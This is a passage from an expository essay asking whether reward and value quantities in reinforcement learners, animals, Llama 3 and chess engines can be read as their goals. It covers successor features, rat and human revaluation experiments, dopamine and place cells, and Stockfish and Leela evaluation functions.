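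Q = ψ · w

If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then ψ is the SR and w is R. With other features, the division between ψ and w is not unique.

The maze can be described with two features, "food" and "water". The bowl of food has features (1, 0), the bowl of water has (0, 1), and every other state has (0, 0). Weights of (10, 4) give the right rewards. Going left has successor features (0.81, 0) and going right has (0, 0.81). Applying the weights to these gives the same values as before, 8.1 and 3.24.

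The first feature could instead be "food or water". The food would still have features (1, 0), but the water would have (1, 1). Weights of (10, −6) then give 10 for the food and 10 − 6 = 4 for the water. Going right has successor features (0.81, 0.81), so its value is 8.1 − 4.86 = 3.24. Every reward and value is the same as before, but the weight for the water feature has gone from 4 to −6. The −6 means only that water is worth 6 less than food, though someone who read the weights as tastes might conclude that the agent disliked water.

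The general rule is that for any invertible matrix A, one can replace

φ with Aφ, ψ with Aψ, and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw

and all rewards and values will stay the same. The superscript T means that rows and columns change places. In the example, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rule holds because A and its inverse cancel when the features meet the weights, and because an expected total of mixed features is the same mixture of the expected totals. Murphy writes the successor features of all states as (I − γP)⁻¹Φ, where Φ lists the features of each state, and this form makes it clear that any mixing of the columns of Φ passes straight through to the result.

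Barreto and colleagues mention the even more extreme choice of using the reward itself as a feature. That single feature, with a weight of 1, is then enough, and its successor feature is the action value. The supposedly factual part now contains all the agent's preferences, and the weight of 1 would be the same for any agent.

### Features that the agent learns

Engineers often let the agent learn its features, which makes the weights even harder to interpret. In the object-collecting tasks, Barreto and colleagues compared agents given features that predicted rewards perfectly with agents that had learned features from their first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner. Features can therefore be useful even if they don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

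Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that the values and policies obtained from successor features depend only on the features' linear span, the set of reward functions that weighted sums of the features can express. For example, the features "food" and "water" have the same span as the features "food or water" and "water". Ollivier works out which spans give the best average performance on new tasks, and can choose any convenient set of features that has a given span.

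Some methods impose extra conditions on the features, which narrow the choice but still leave more than one option. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a common technique that encourages the features to be uncorrelated and equal in scale, but this still permits any rotation. If the agent visits food and water equally often, "food" and "water" could be rotated into "food plus water" and "food minus water", each divided by √2. The weights would change from (10, 4) to about (9.9, 4.2), but the rewards would stay the same. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, one learning method recovers the true features of the world, but only up to a linear transformation, the same kind of change that turned the weight of 4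 into −6.

Learned features can also shift during training. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) trains the features and successor features together. It holds the features fixed while fitting the weights to predict rewards, because adjusting both at once can make learning unstable. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the environment's dynamics change over time, so the features have to adapt, and a weight of 4 on the second feature might mean different things in different months.

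Some methods try to learn features that work for any reward function. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced the forward-backward representation, which describes each action by the future it leads to (forward) and each state by the ways of reaching it (backward). Given a new reward function, the agent averages the backward descriptions, weighted by reward, to get a short list of numbers, z. It uses z both to represent the task and to select a policy for it.

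*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation of this kind needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are always badly wrong for some reward functions. In the maze, for example, if "food or water" were the only feature and the agent visited both bowls equally often, the best weight would be 7 and the agent could not represent a preference for food.

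Zheng and colleagues also point out that the features and the policies depend on each other. They avoid this circularity by learning features for a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. This reduced errors by a factor of about 100,000 in small test problems and improved performance on new rewards by an average of 24% across ten simulated control tasks. Their result suggests that features work better when they don't have to adapt to changing goals, although they then describe what follows from the past behaviour recorded in the data.

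### When the weights have a definite meaning

Fixing the features removes the ambiguity in the weights. With one feature per state, each weight is the reward for that state, though potential shaping could still change the rewards without changing the best policies. A designer can also supply features whose meaning is known. In another experiment by Barreto and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had one feature for each of 12 targets, based on the distance to it. A weight of 1 on the third target and 0 on the others clearly meant that the task was to reach the third target.

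Fixed features are not enough to make a weight a desire, however. An agent could have "food or water" and "water" built in for life, and the −6 on "water" would still measure how much less it values water than food. To read weights as separate likes and dislikes, we need independent reasons to treat the features as the things the agent cares about. An animal might have one signal that responds to nutrients and regulates digestion, and another that responds to water and regulates thirst. Those signals would give us a reason, independent of the equation Q = ψ · w, to describe the animal in terms of food and water.

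The way an agent learns can supply another reason. Suppose two agents have the same rewards, one with the features "food" and "water" and the other with "food or water" and "water". Their choices in the maze are identical until the food disappears. Each agent then corrects its weights only from visits to the empty bowl, changing only the weights of features present there. The first agent's weights go from (10, 4) to (0, 4), and it turns right for the water. The second agent's weights go from (10, −6) to (0, −6). It now assigns water a reward of −6, which makes going right worth −4.86 and going left worth 0, so it returns to the empty bowl. If both agents refitted their weights to all the rewards they remembered, they would agree again.

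## Experiments that change the reward or the route after learning

Two agents can behave identically in a familiar maze and then differ as soon as the food disappears. Psychologists use such changes to find out what an animal or a person has stored. In a procedure called revaluation, they let the subject learn a task, change how much an outcome is worth or the route to it, and watch what the subject does next.

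The subject has to discover the change without repeating the whole task. If a rat could walk from the start to the emptied bowl a few times, ordinary TD learning would correct its stored values, and the rat would behave like a planner. So experimenters reveal the change separately, for instance by placing the rat beside the bowl, and then test its first choices from the start. They usually withhold the reward during the test so that the rat can't learn from the changed outcome.

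### What each kind of learner gets wrong

| Change after learning | Stored action values | Successor representation | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome loses its worth | Doesn't adjust | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| A reward appears in a familiar place | Doesn't adjust | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Part of the route changes, and the subject sees only that part | Doesn't adjust | Doesn't adjust from further away | Adjusts |
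| A reward appears in a place the subject had learned to pass by | Doesn't adjust | Doesn't adjust if its map reflects its old choices | Adjusts |
| A bodily need changes an outcome's worth before the subject tries it again | Doesn't adjust | Adjusts only if it can work out the new reward | Adjusts only if it can work out the new reward |

In the last case, the subject has had no chance to experience the outcome's new worth. An SR or a full model predicts what will follow an action, but the agent also needs the right reward for the predicted outcome.

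The learners differ in which tests they can pass, not in how fast they learn. Russek and colleagues varied the settings of their simulated learners and found none that let a learner pass a test it was supposed to fail, but poor settings could make a capable learner fail. An animal's success is therefore more informative than its failure. They also mention early evidence that rats can take the correct detour when a familiar path is blocked, which is one reason they doubt that a simple SR could be an animal's only method.

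Russek and colleagues point out that even an agent with stored values can match a planner if it replays enough moves between training and the test. So a rat that passes the test must have connected its action to the changed outcome, but it may have done so before the moment of choice.

### Making a food repellent

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the classic test of this kind. The experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then taught an experimental group to dislike the food it had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats earned sugar pellets, and the experimenters later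 paired eating them with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.

Adams and Dickinson then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food, whether they had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session. General sickness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and later tests confirmed that their aversions were similarly strong.

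A single stored value for pressing can't explain it either. The experimenters had changed the worth of the food separately from the pressing, so the stored value would have been the same in both groups. The rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced. Either an SR or a full model would be enough, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The result also depends on how much the rats were trained. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Adams discovered that rats press less once the food loses its value if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was much longer. A long series of studies confirmed this. The usual explanation is that planning gives way to stored values, which are quicker to use, so a heavily trained rat would press because of what the food used to be worth.

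Later evidence is mixed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), a review, notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), 44 rats that had learned to press for alcohol still pressed less if they had just drunk some, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some became more sensitive to this devaluation over time, and others less. But in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats adjusted to devaluation after one session but not after six. The lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, and this conspicuous signal seems to have encouraged an automatic response.

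The effect of overtraining has been hard to produce in people. In one earlier study, participants pressed keys for M&M's or Fritos on one day or on three, then ate their fill of one snack before the test. More practice appeared to make them less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits through practice, including attempts to replicate that study. The amount of practice alone evidently doesn't determine whether a person or a rat relies on stored values.

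### Two values for the same sugar

In several devaluation experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, one bout of illness after eating sugar did not reduce rats' lever pressing until they had tasted the sugar again. The rats had to experience the sugar as unpleasant before its new worth could affect their pressing, a process the researchers call incentive learning. This resembles the planner with a stored list of rewards, whose entry for sugar stays out of date until the planner samples sugar again.

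But the same rats often became less willing to push open the panel in front of the food, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues therefore trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to press the lever first. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after drinking the sugar solution, and the other eight received it six hours later, which was too late to put them off it.

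In the test the next day, with no sugar available, the two groups performed the initial action about equally often, but the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the final action less. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the initial action but had no further effect on the final one.

A learner with one reward for sugar couldn't easily produce this pattern. It would reduce both actions if that reward were up to date and neither if it were out of date. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rat's experience of the sugar's worth controls actions far from the reward, while those close to the reward depend on a Pavlovian process, in which cues for the reward directly attract or repel the animal.

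Lesion studies also point to more than one system. Russek and colleagues review evidence that damage to a circuit through the inner, or dorsomedial, part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevents rats from adjusting to devaluation. After damage to a neighbouring circuit through the outer, or dorsolateral, part, even overtrained rats adjust. An intact rat therefore seems to value its actions in at least two ways, which disagree when a familiar food becomes repellent, so anyone looking for a single utility function in its brain would have to choose between them.

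### A repulsive cue that became attractive

In the devaluation experiments, a rat could taste the food or feel ill before the test. Robinson and Berridge (2013) removed this opportunity in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Whenever a particular lever slid out of the wall, their rats received a squirt of solution as salty as the Dead Sea, and they soon learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it, jumped on it and gnawed it before they had tasted the salt again.

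*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains why salt is so useful for this purpose. Laboratory diets contain plenty of sodium, so a rat has almost certainly never been deficient in it. It can't have learned from experience that salt is good when it lacks sodium.

Suppose the salt had a reward of −10 during training and came one step after the lever. With γ = 0.9, a TD learner would give the lever a value of −9, and depleting the learner's sodium wouldn't change that value. If the learner kept a separate value for the lever when short of sodium, that value would still be its initial one, perhaps 0, because the learner had never met the lever in that state. The learner might then ignore the lever but would have no reason to jump on it.

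An SR doesn't solve the problem on its own. It correctly predicts that salt follows the lever, but if the agent learned its rewards by tasting, its reward for salt is still −10. A full model with the same rewards also values the lever at −9. Replay wouldn't help, because every remembered taste was unpleasant. The agent needs a rule that works out what salt is worth now from the current condition of its body.

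*Reward Bases* provides such a rule by dividing reward into types, such as food, water and salt. The agent uses TD learning to keep a separate value function for each type, and adds these together using weights that depend on its needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Here V₁ is the expected discounted amount of the first type of reward and m₁ is its current weight. If that reward is salt and one unit follows the lever, the lever's V₁ is 0.9. With a weight of −10, the lever is worth −9. If sodium depletion changes the weight to +10, the lever is immediately worth +9, although the agent has learned nothing.

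This takes less memory than an SR. For a world with 1,000 states and five types of reward, the agent stores 5,000 values instead of a million entries. But the agent can adjust only to changes in whole types of reward. If someone emptied one food bowl while the agent was still hungry, its stored value for food at the start of the maze would be outdated, as any other kind of stored value would be.

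The weights might come from a rule about the body's needs. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) uses homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to a set point. If the set point for sodium is 100 units and a mouthful of salt water adds 10, the mouthful has a reward of −10 when the body is at 100 units, because it moves the body 10 units away from the set point. At 60 units, its reward is +10 because it moves the body 10 units closer. In the simulations, these agents approached or avoided salt water depending on how salty it was.

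The homeostatic rule stays the same when the reward for salt changes sign, so it is a better candidate for a lasting goal than the current reward for salt. But an agent that used this rule and combined all its past rewards into one value for the lever would still avoid the lever. Explaining the salt experiment requires both a reward that depends on the body's state and a prediction that keeps salt separate from other outcomes.

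The experiment therefore reveals something about the form in which a rat stores worth, but it doesn't show what the rat ultimately wants. The rat would approach the lever if it wanted a salty taste whenever it was short of sodium, if it wanted its sodium to return to normal and treated the taste as a sign that this was about to happen, or if it wanted whatever internal signal the salt produces.

Experimenters can separate taste from sodium with lithium chloride, which tastes much like table salt but contains no sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) simulated rats choosing between the two. The simulated rats learned to value the sodium at only about half its true value, because they split the credit equally between solutions that tasted alike. When potassium chloride replaced the lithium chloride, they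 learned the true value. So an agent whose reward rule concerns sodium can come to pursue a taste that doesn't provide sodium. Experiments like this narrow down the reward rule but leave open whether the rat cares about its sodium balance or only about the signals that the rule produces.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

An SR and a full model both adjust when an outcome becomes worthless, so telling them apart requires changing the route. Ida Momennejad and colleagues made this comparison in people in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task of this kind. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, with each sequence followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences only from the second picture onward. In the reward condition, the two rewards had changed places. In the transition condition, the third pictures had changed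 places, but each still led to its original reward. Participants then chose between the two opening pictures.

In both conditions, the opening picture that had been worse was now the better one. An SR agent's values would reflect this change only in the reward condition. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as a learner that relied partly on an SR would.

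Another explanation is that people have a full model but update its rewards faster than its transitions. To rule this out, researchers can put a large new reward in a place that people have learned to pass by. A planner that learns quickly about rewards should find it, but a standard SR agent should not, because its map predicts that it will keep passing that place by.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, included this condition in a study of 520 people who drank alcohol, half of whom had high-risk drinking habits. Participants searched a virtual apartment for cash or a virtual bar for their favourite drinks. Each environment had ten states and four paths. Participants made 24 trips from the beginning, then nine from halfway along, where they discovered what had changed. They then had five test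 trials from the beginning, without finding out whether they had chosen well.

The clearest comparison comes from the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, whose odds of switching to the newly best path were about 1,192 times higher after a change in reward than after a change in transitions. After a transition change, they switched no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to switch. In this respect they resembled SR agents more closely than expected under the theory of a partial SR.

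But participants were also good at finding a new reward in a place they had learned to pass by, which a standard SR agent would have failed to do. Their odds of switching were 765 times higher in this condition than after a transition change, and didn't differ significantly from their odds after an ordinary reward change. Musial and colleagues checked whether participants had visited the neglected path often enough to keep it in their maps, but participants had taken it on only about 1% of learning trials.

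The researchers suggest that people may use an SR based on random choices instead of their own. This map gives some weight to every available path, so a new reward on any of them changes the value of the starting state. Like Piray and Daw's map, it reduces the influence of old goals, but it still fails when transitions change.

A planner that updates rewards faster than transitions would also produce the main pattern of results. Musial and colleagues found that the best-fitting model mixed stored values with a simplified random-choice SR that covered only a few important places. Participants also responded faster after transition changes (about 529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (about 576). This is some evidence against the idea that they were planning with a poorly updated model, since planning should take time even if the model is wrong. But the researchers say their data can't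 settle the matter, and they had not specified the random-choice SR before the experiment. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* proposes another explanation, based on memories of individual episodes.

Both high-risk and low-risk drinkers also seemed to rely more on stored values and less on the map when the task took place in the virtual bar. The researchers had expected the two groups to differ in how much they used the map, but found no difference. If this interpretation is right, the same person might compare options using a map and a list of rewards at home, but use stored values in a bar. Their values as measured in one place might then not apply in the other.

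### Dopamine and the TD error

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about what a brain stores. The best-known direct evidence from the brain concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and food with a reward of 10 follows one step later. At first, a TD learner has an error of 10 at the food. After learning, it values the food at 10 and the light at 9, so the food no longer causes an error. There is now an error of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 when the light comes on, because the agent moves from a state worth about 0 to one worth 9. If no food follows the light, the error is −9.

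Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire brief bursts in response to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict rewards. Russek and colleagues describe a common theory in which these bursts adjust the connections between the cortex and the striatum, where the brain stores values. On this theory, dopamine is the error that corrects the values, not the reward function or the value function, although people often call it the brain's reward signal. The error can fall to zero even when the reward is as good as ever.

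In TD learning with γ = 0, by contrast, the error is for immediate reward alone, and the light would never cause one because it doesn't bring any reward itself. According to Russek and colleagues, brain scans of people have also shown activity that matches this kind of error. The brain may therefore keep an estimate of immediate reward as well as estimates of long-run value, as an SR agent or a planner would.

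Other findings suggest that dopamine is involved in planning as well as in simple TD learning. Russek and colleagues propose that the same error signal could train different parts of the striatum using different inputs. It would train a stored value if the input represents only where the animal is now, and a weight for each future state if the input is an SR.

Berridge and Robinson (1998) argue in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine produces the power of a reward or its cue to attract the animal, which they call incentive salience or "wanting". From a review of the literature and a new study of how animals respond to rewards after losing dopamine, they concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning to predict it. On their theory, dopamine affects how attractive something is at the moment of choice, whereas on the rival TD theory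 it affects later choices by changing stored values.

The sudden attraction of the lever fits this second account, because the animals' state changed what an old cue was worth without any new learning. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, did not change the animals' appetite for salt, though it did change their drinking of water. So dopamine activity can reflect how much an animal needs salt even when the animal doesn't need dopamine in that area to seek it. Attraction to a cue for salt may still depend on dopamine in a way that consuming salt does not.

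### A predictive map in the hippocampus

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman present evidence for their proposal that place cells store an SR. These cells are in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation.

When an animal repeatedly runs the same way along a track, a cell that predicts a visit to the middle should begin to fire before the animal gets there. The area in which the cell fires should therefore stretch back towards the start, and experimenters have observed this. If the cell represented only distance from the middle, it would fire equally on both sides. Barriers also affect cells that fire near them more than cells that fire farther away. This is expected if the cells encode an SR, because barriers change which places can soon follow one another.

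The theory extends beyond physical space. In one study that Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated, people watched sequences of abstract patterns in a brain scanner. Patterns that tended to lead to the same successors produced similar activity in the hippocampus. In another study, people learned to find objects in a virtual city where they could teleport between some distant places. Hippocampal activity became more similar for objects that were close together in space or in travel time.

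Evidence about rewards is more mixed. When rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to find a hidden platform, more place-cell areas were centred in the segment containing the platform than in any other, and the segment before it had the second most. An SR based on the rats' usual route reproduces this. It also predicts larger areas near the platform, but the areas there were about the same size as elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that the SR is therefore an incomplete account, although their paper *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* had cited observations of larger areas near rewards.

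Rewards affect an SR only by changing the animal's behaviour. If the hippocampus contains an SR, extra activity near food may therefore represent only that the animal usually goes there, not how much it wants the food.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses an SR to explain why the way animals move about affects what they learn by exploring without reward. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) adds an SR to an actor-critic learner.

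### TD errors in a language model

Similar quantities can appear in a system that nobody designed as a reinforcement learner. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta trained to predict the next token, or piece of text. They gave it three tasks in its prompt and found that it could solve simple reinforcement learning problems from the examples there, without any change to its parameters.

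The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few simpler features. Some of these features closely matched TD errors. In a task where the model had to learn which items follow one another instead of collecting rewards, other features resembled the signals that train an SR. When the researchers altered the relevant features, the model's TD errors and action values changed, so the features were involved in the computation.

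This is better evidence than a match between a theory and brain activity, because the researchers could intervene on the quantity they had identified. But it also shows how little we can infer about a system's ultimate goals from a TD error. A system can more easily predict the next token in a record of someone's choices if it can work out which choice would bring more reward. Llama could therefore compute action values to predict the next token, without wanting the rewards in the prompt. Given a prompt with different rewards, it would compute different values, even though its parameters, and any lasting aims they might contain, would be the same.

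## The chess engine's evaluation function

A chess engine searches through possible continuations of a game. It can rarely search to the end, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. In most positions the engine chooses its move by comparing these scores, although a high score does not itself win the game. The scores are easier to study than the values in a rat's brain or in Llama, because engineers either write the evaluation function themselves or train it for a known purpose.

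### Minimax search

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out a method that many engines still use in a refined form. A high score is good for White and a low score is good for Black. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program stops there and scores the nine resulting positions:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case for White |
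|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

The worst-case scores come from Shannon's example, and the other scores are invented. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so move B is worth −7 to White even though one reply leads to +9. White therefore plays A.

To look further ahead, the program works back from the end of every line, taking the lowest score where it is Black's turn and the highest where it is White's, which is why the method is called minimax. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation for the best policy, with a hostile opponent in place of chance. Each extra ply, or move by one side, multiplies the number of positions to score. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a six-ply search has to score about a billion positions.

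### Perfect and approximate evaluation

Chess involves no chance once play begins, and both players can see the whole board. Shannon explains that every position is therefore won for White, drawn or lost for White if both sides play perfectly. A perfect evaluation function would give these positions +1, 0 and −1. A program with this function would only need to look one ply ahead and choose a move with the highest score. A simple function of this kind exists for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, and engineers had already built a machine that played it perfectly.

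For chess, the only known way to calculate the function was to follow every line of play to the end of the game, and Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines. Two players who could do this would know the result from the starting position, so one would resign or they would agree to a draw without making a move.

In the terms of reinforcement learning, the perfect evaluation is a value function. It gives the return from each position under best play by both sides, without discounting, when the only rewards are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A practical program needs an approximation, and Shannon suggested this one:

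score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are usually weak. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates, and thought that principles like these had only "a kind of statistical validity".

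The king's weight of 200 represents losing the game. Players never capture a king, because the game ends at checkmate, when the king can't escape capture. Shannon included checkmate "artificially" by treating the king as a piece worth more than everything else on the board together. The formula therefore puts the object of the game on the same scale as things that merely help to achieve it, such as an extra queen, which is worth 9 because players who have one usually win.

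### A queen or a checkmate

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on c3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the knight can capture the queen. White can also give checkmate by moving the rook to e8. The rook then attacks the king along the back row, Black's own pawns block the king's escape, and no Black piece can capture the rook or get in its way.

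Apart from the kings, White has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 points of material and Black has 9 + 3 = 12, so the position starts at −1. If the program counts only material, the two moves score as follows:

| Depth of search | Knight takes queen | Rook to e8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | +8 | −1 |
| 3 plies | +8 | +198 |

At one ply, the program takes the queen, because the rook's move captures nothing and the formula doesn't register checkmate until someone captures the king. At three plies, the program finds that White can take the king whatever Black does. Black's best reply by this count is to capture the pawn on g2, which leaves White with 10 points to Black's 12, plus 200 for the king. A modern engine recognises checkmate from the rules and would find this one sooner.

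Taking the queen would also win this game, but more slowly. The difference matters more when the mating line requires a sacrifice. Shannon predicted that a program of this type would readily give up its queen for checkmate if its search covered the whole combination.

### Whether the score is the engine's goal

When none of the lines an engine searches reaches the end of the game, the evaluation function alone ranks them. Changing its weights changes how the program plays. Shannon expected high weights on positional weaknesses to produce a "positional-type player" rather than one that looks for forced combinations. A program with only the rules would have no basis for choosing a move in most positions, because its search would find no checkmate. Shannon played a few games against a strategy of choosing legal moves at random, and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. An engine therefore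 looks as though it is trying to win mostly because of its evaluation function.

However, deeper search can overturn any score. The +8 for capturing the queen was a correct count of material, but the program discarded it after searching further. The replacement is usually another score, produced by applying the same function to a position later in the line. If the program's goal were simply a high score, it would have no reason to favor the score after three plies over the score after one. Giving later positions precedence makes sense if the score is an estimate of how the game will go, because the later estimates are better informed.

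Engineers also replace an evaluation function when another one wins more games. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, has regularly won computer chess championships. When its developers introduced a neural network for evaluation in Stockfish 12, the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor. They removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1. In August 2026 they replaced the network again, after the tests described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). The new network was slower and lost slightly more games than it won in one test of quick games (98,082 to 97,403), but in a test with much more thinking time it won 18,989 games and lost 18,641.

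This history is better evidence of the developers' goal than of the program's. A better reason to doubt that the score is the engine's own goal is that an engine that could search to the end of every line would not need the score. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation*, the only values left would be −1, 0 and 1. A person who could foresee the outcome of every choice would still have to want something in order to choose. An engine with perfect foresight would likewise need a rule for which finished games count as wins, but it would not need the weights of 9 and 5.

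A defender of the evaluation function can reply that no real engine can search every line to the end of the game. In most middlegame positions, a depth-limited engine has only its evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. It can even miss a checkmate because it skips moves that look unpromising. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine discards more than 90% of moves to save time, so it sometimes misses a short mate that a plain minimax search would have found at a lower depth. The goal of checkmate may therefore describe the engine's designers, or an ideal engine, better than the running program.

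Some errors also look as if the program is pursuing the score. Suppose White's queen captures Black's queen, and Black is about to recapture. A program that stopped searching between the two captures would count White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore proposed evaluating only quiet positions, in which no such exchange is under way.

A related error, which programmers call the horizon effect, can make a program throw away material. Suppose a program that searches four plies ahead will lose a rook whatever it does. If it loses the rook within those four plies, the score is −5. If it first gives up a pawn with check, the rook isn't lost until the sixth ply, beyond its search, and the score is −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn, then loses the rook anyway and ends at −6. An observer might well say that it was protecting its score at the expense of its position.

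But the same program keeps the pawn if it can search two plies further, because it then compares −5 with −6. The simplest explanation of the error is that the program wrongly predicted that the rook would survive. So the horizon effect is weaker evidence than it first appears that the score is the program's goal, although a program that can never search further will keep making the error.

The way engines use their scores also counts against treating the scores as rewards. An engine compares the scores at the ends of lines and doesn't add up the scores along the way. If it did, having an extra queen would earn it about 9 points on every move, and it could gain by postponing checkmate, much as the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of its ladder. The engine avoids this because it uses each score as a forecast, which the next score replaces.

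### Where winning enters Stockfish

When a line reaches checkmate or a draw, Stockfish's search uses the result given by the rules of chess instead of the network's evaluation. The engine can also consult tablebases, which store the solutions to endgames with few pieces. It reports a tablebase win as 200.00 minus 0.01 for each ply needed to reach it, so nearer wins score higher. A score of 199.50, for example, means that the engine has found a forced route of 50 plies to a tablebase win.

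The network scores all other positions, and what it is trained to predict has changed over time. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the first networks on the scores that moderate-depth searches gave to millions of positions, so the networks learned to predict those scores without searching. The training program now converts search scores into expected game results and can blend them with the actual results in any proportion the developers choose.

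For Stockfish 19, the latest major release, the developers rescored all the training positions, hundreds of billions of them, with a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Much of what Stockfish's network learns about winning therefore comes from Leela's evaluations. If Leela systematically overrated some kind of position, Stockfish's network could learn to overrate it too, and only the game tests or a search to the end of the line would reveal the mistake.

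In Stockfish, a displayed score of +1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of 0 means that wins and losses are equally likely, but nearly all games from such positions are draws.

The developers have to update this scale as the engine changes. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), they analysed about two million games and reduced the number of internal units that count as +1 from 385 to 304. A position that the engine would have displayed as +0.78 now appears as about +1.00. The update changed only the displayed values, not the engine's moves, just as multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves an agent's choices unchanged. Reading the score as a probability of winning relies on a conversion that the developers worked out afterwards from the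 engine's games.

### AlphaZero and its successors

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero follows the same approach, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe how it works in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. A single network has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. The engine uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions the value head rates highly. The engine then plays the move it has explored most often.

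After each game, training uses the result as the label for every position in that game and adjusts the value head towards it. It also adjusts the policy head towards the share of visits that the search gave to each move. If an engineer reversed the result labels, the value head would learn to give high scores to losing positions, and the search would favour moves that lead to them.

The value head is trained to predict game results, so it is a value function in the ordinary sense and raises the same doubts about whether a prediction can be a goal. The game results used as training labels resemble a reward function. The engine doesn't use these labels during play, but when its search reaches the end of a game, it applies the same rules that produced them. Winning therefore has a role in both training and the choice of moves, whereas the reward in a simple policy-gradient method is used only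 in training.

### A network that plays without searching

Leela's policy head can also play without search, by choosing the most probable move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that it reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess this way. They wanted to know whether it relied on rules of thumb about the present position or had learned to consider future moves.

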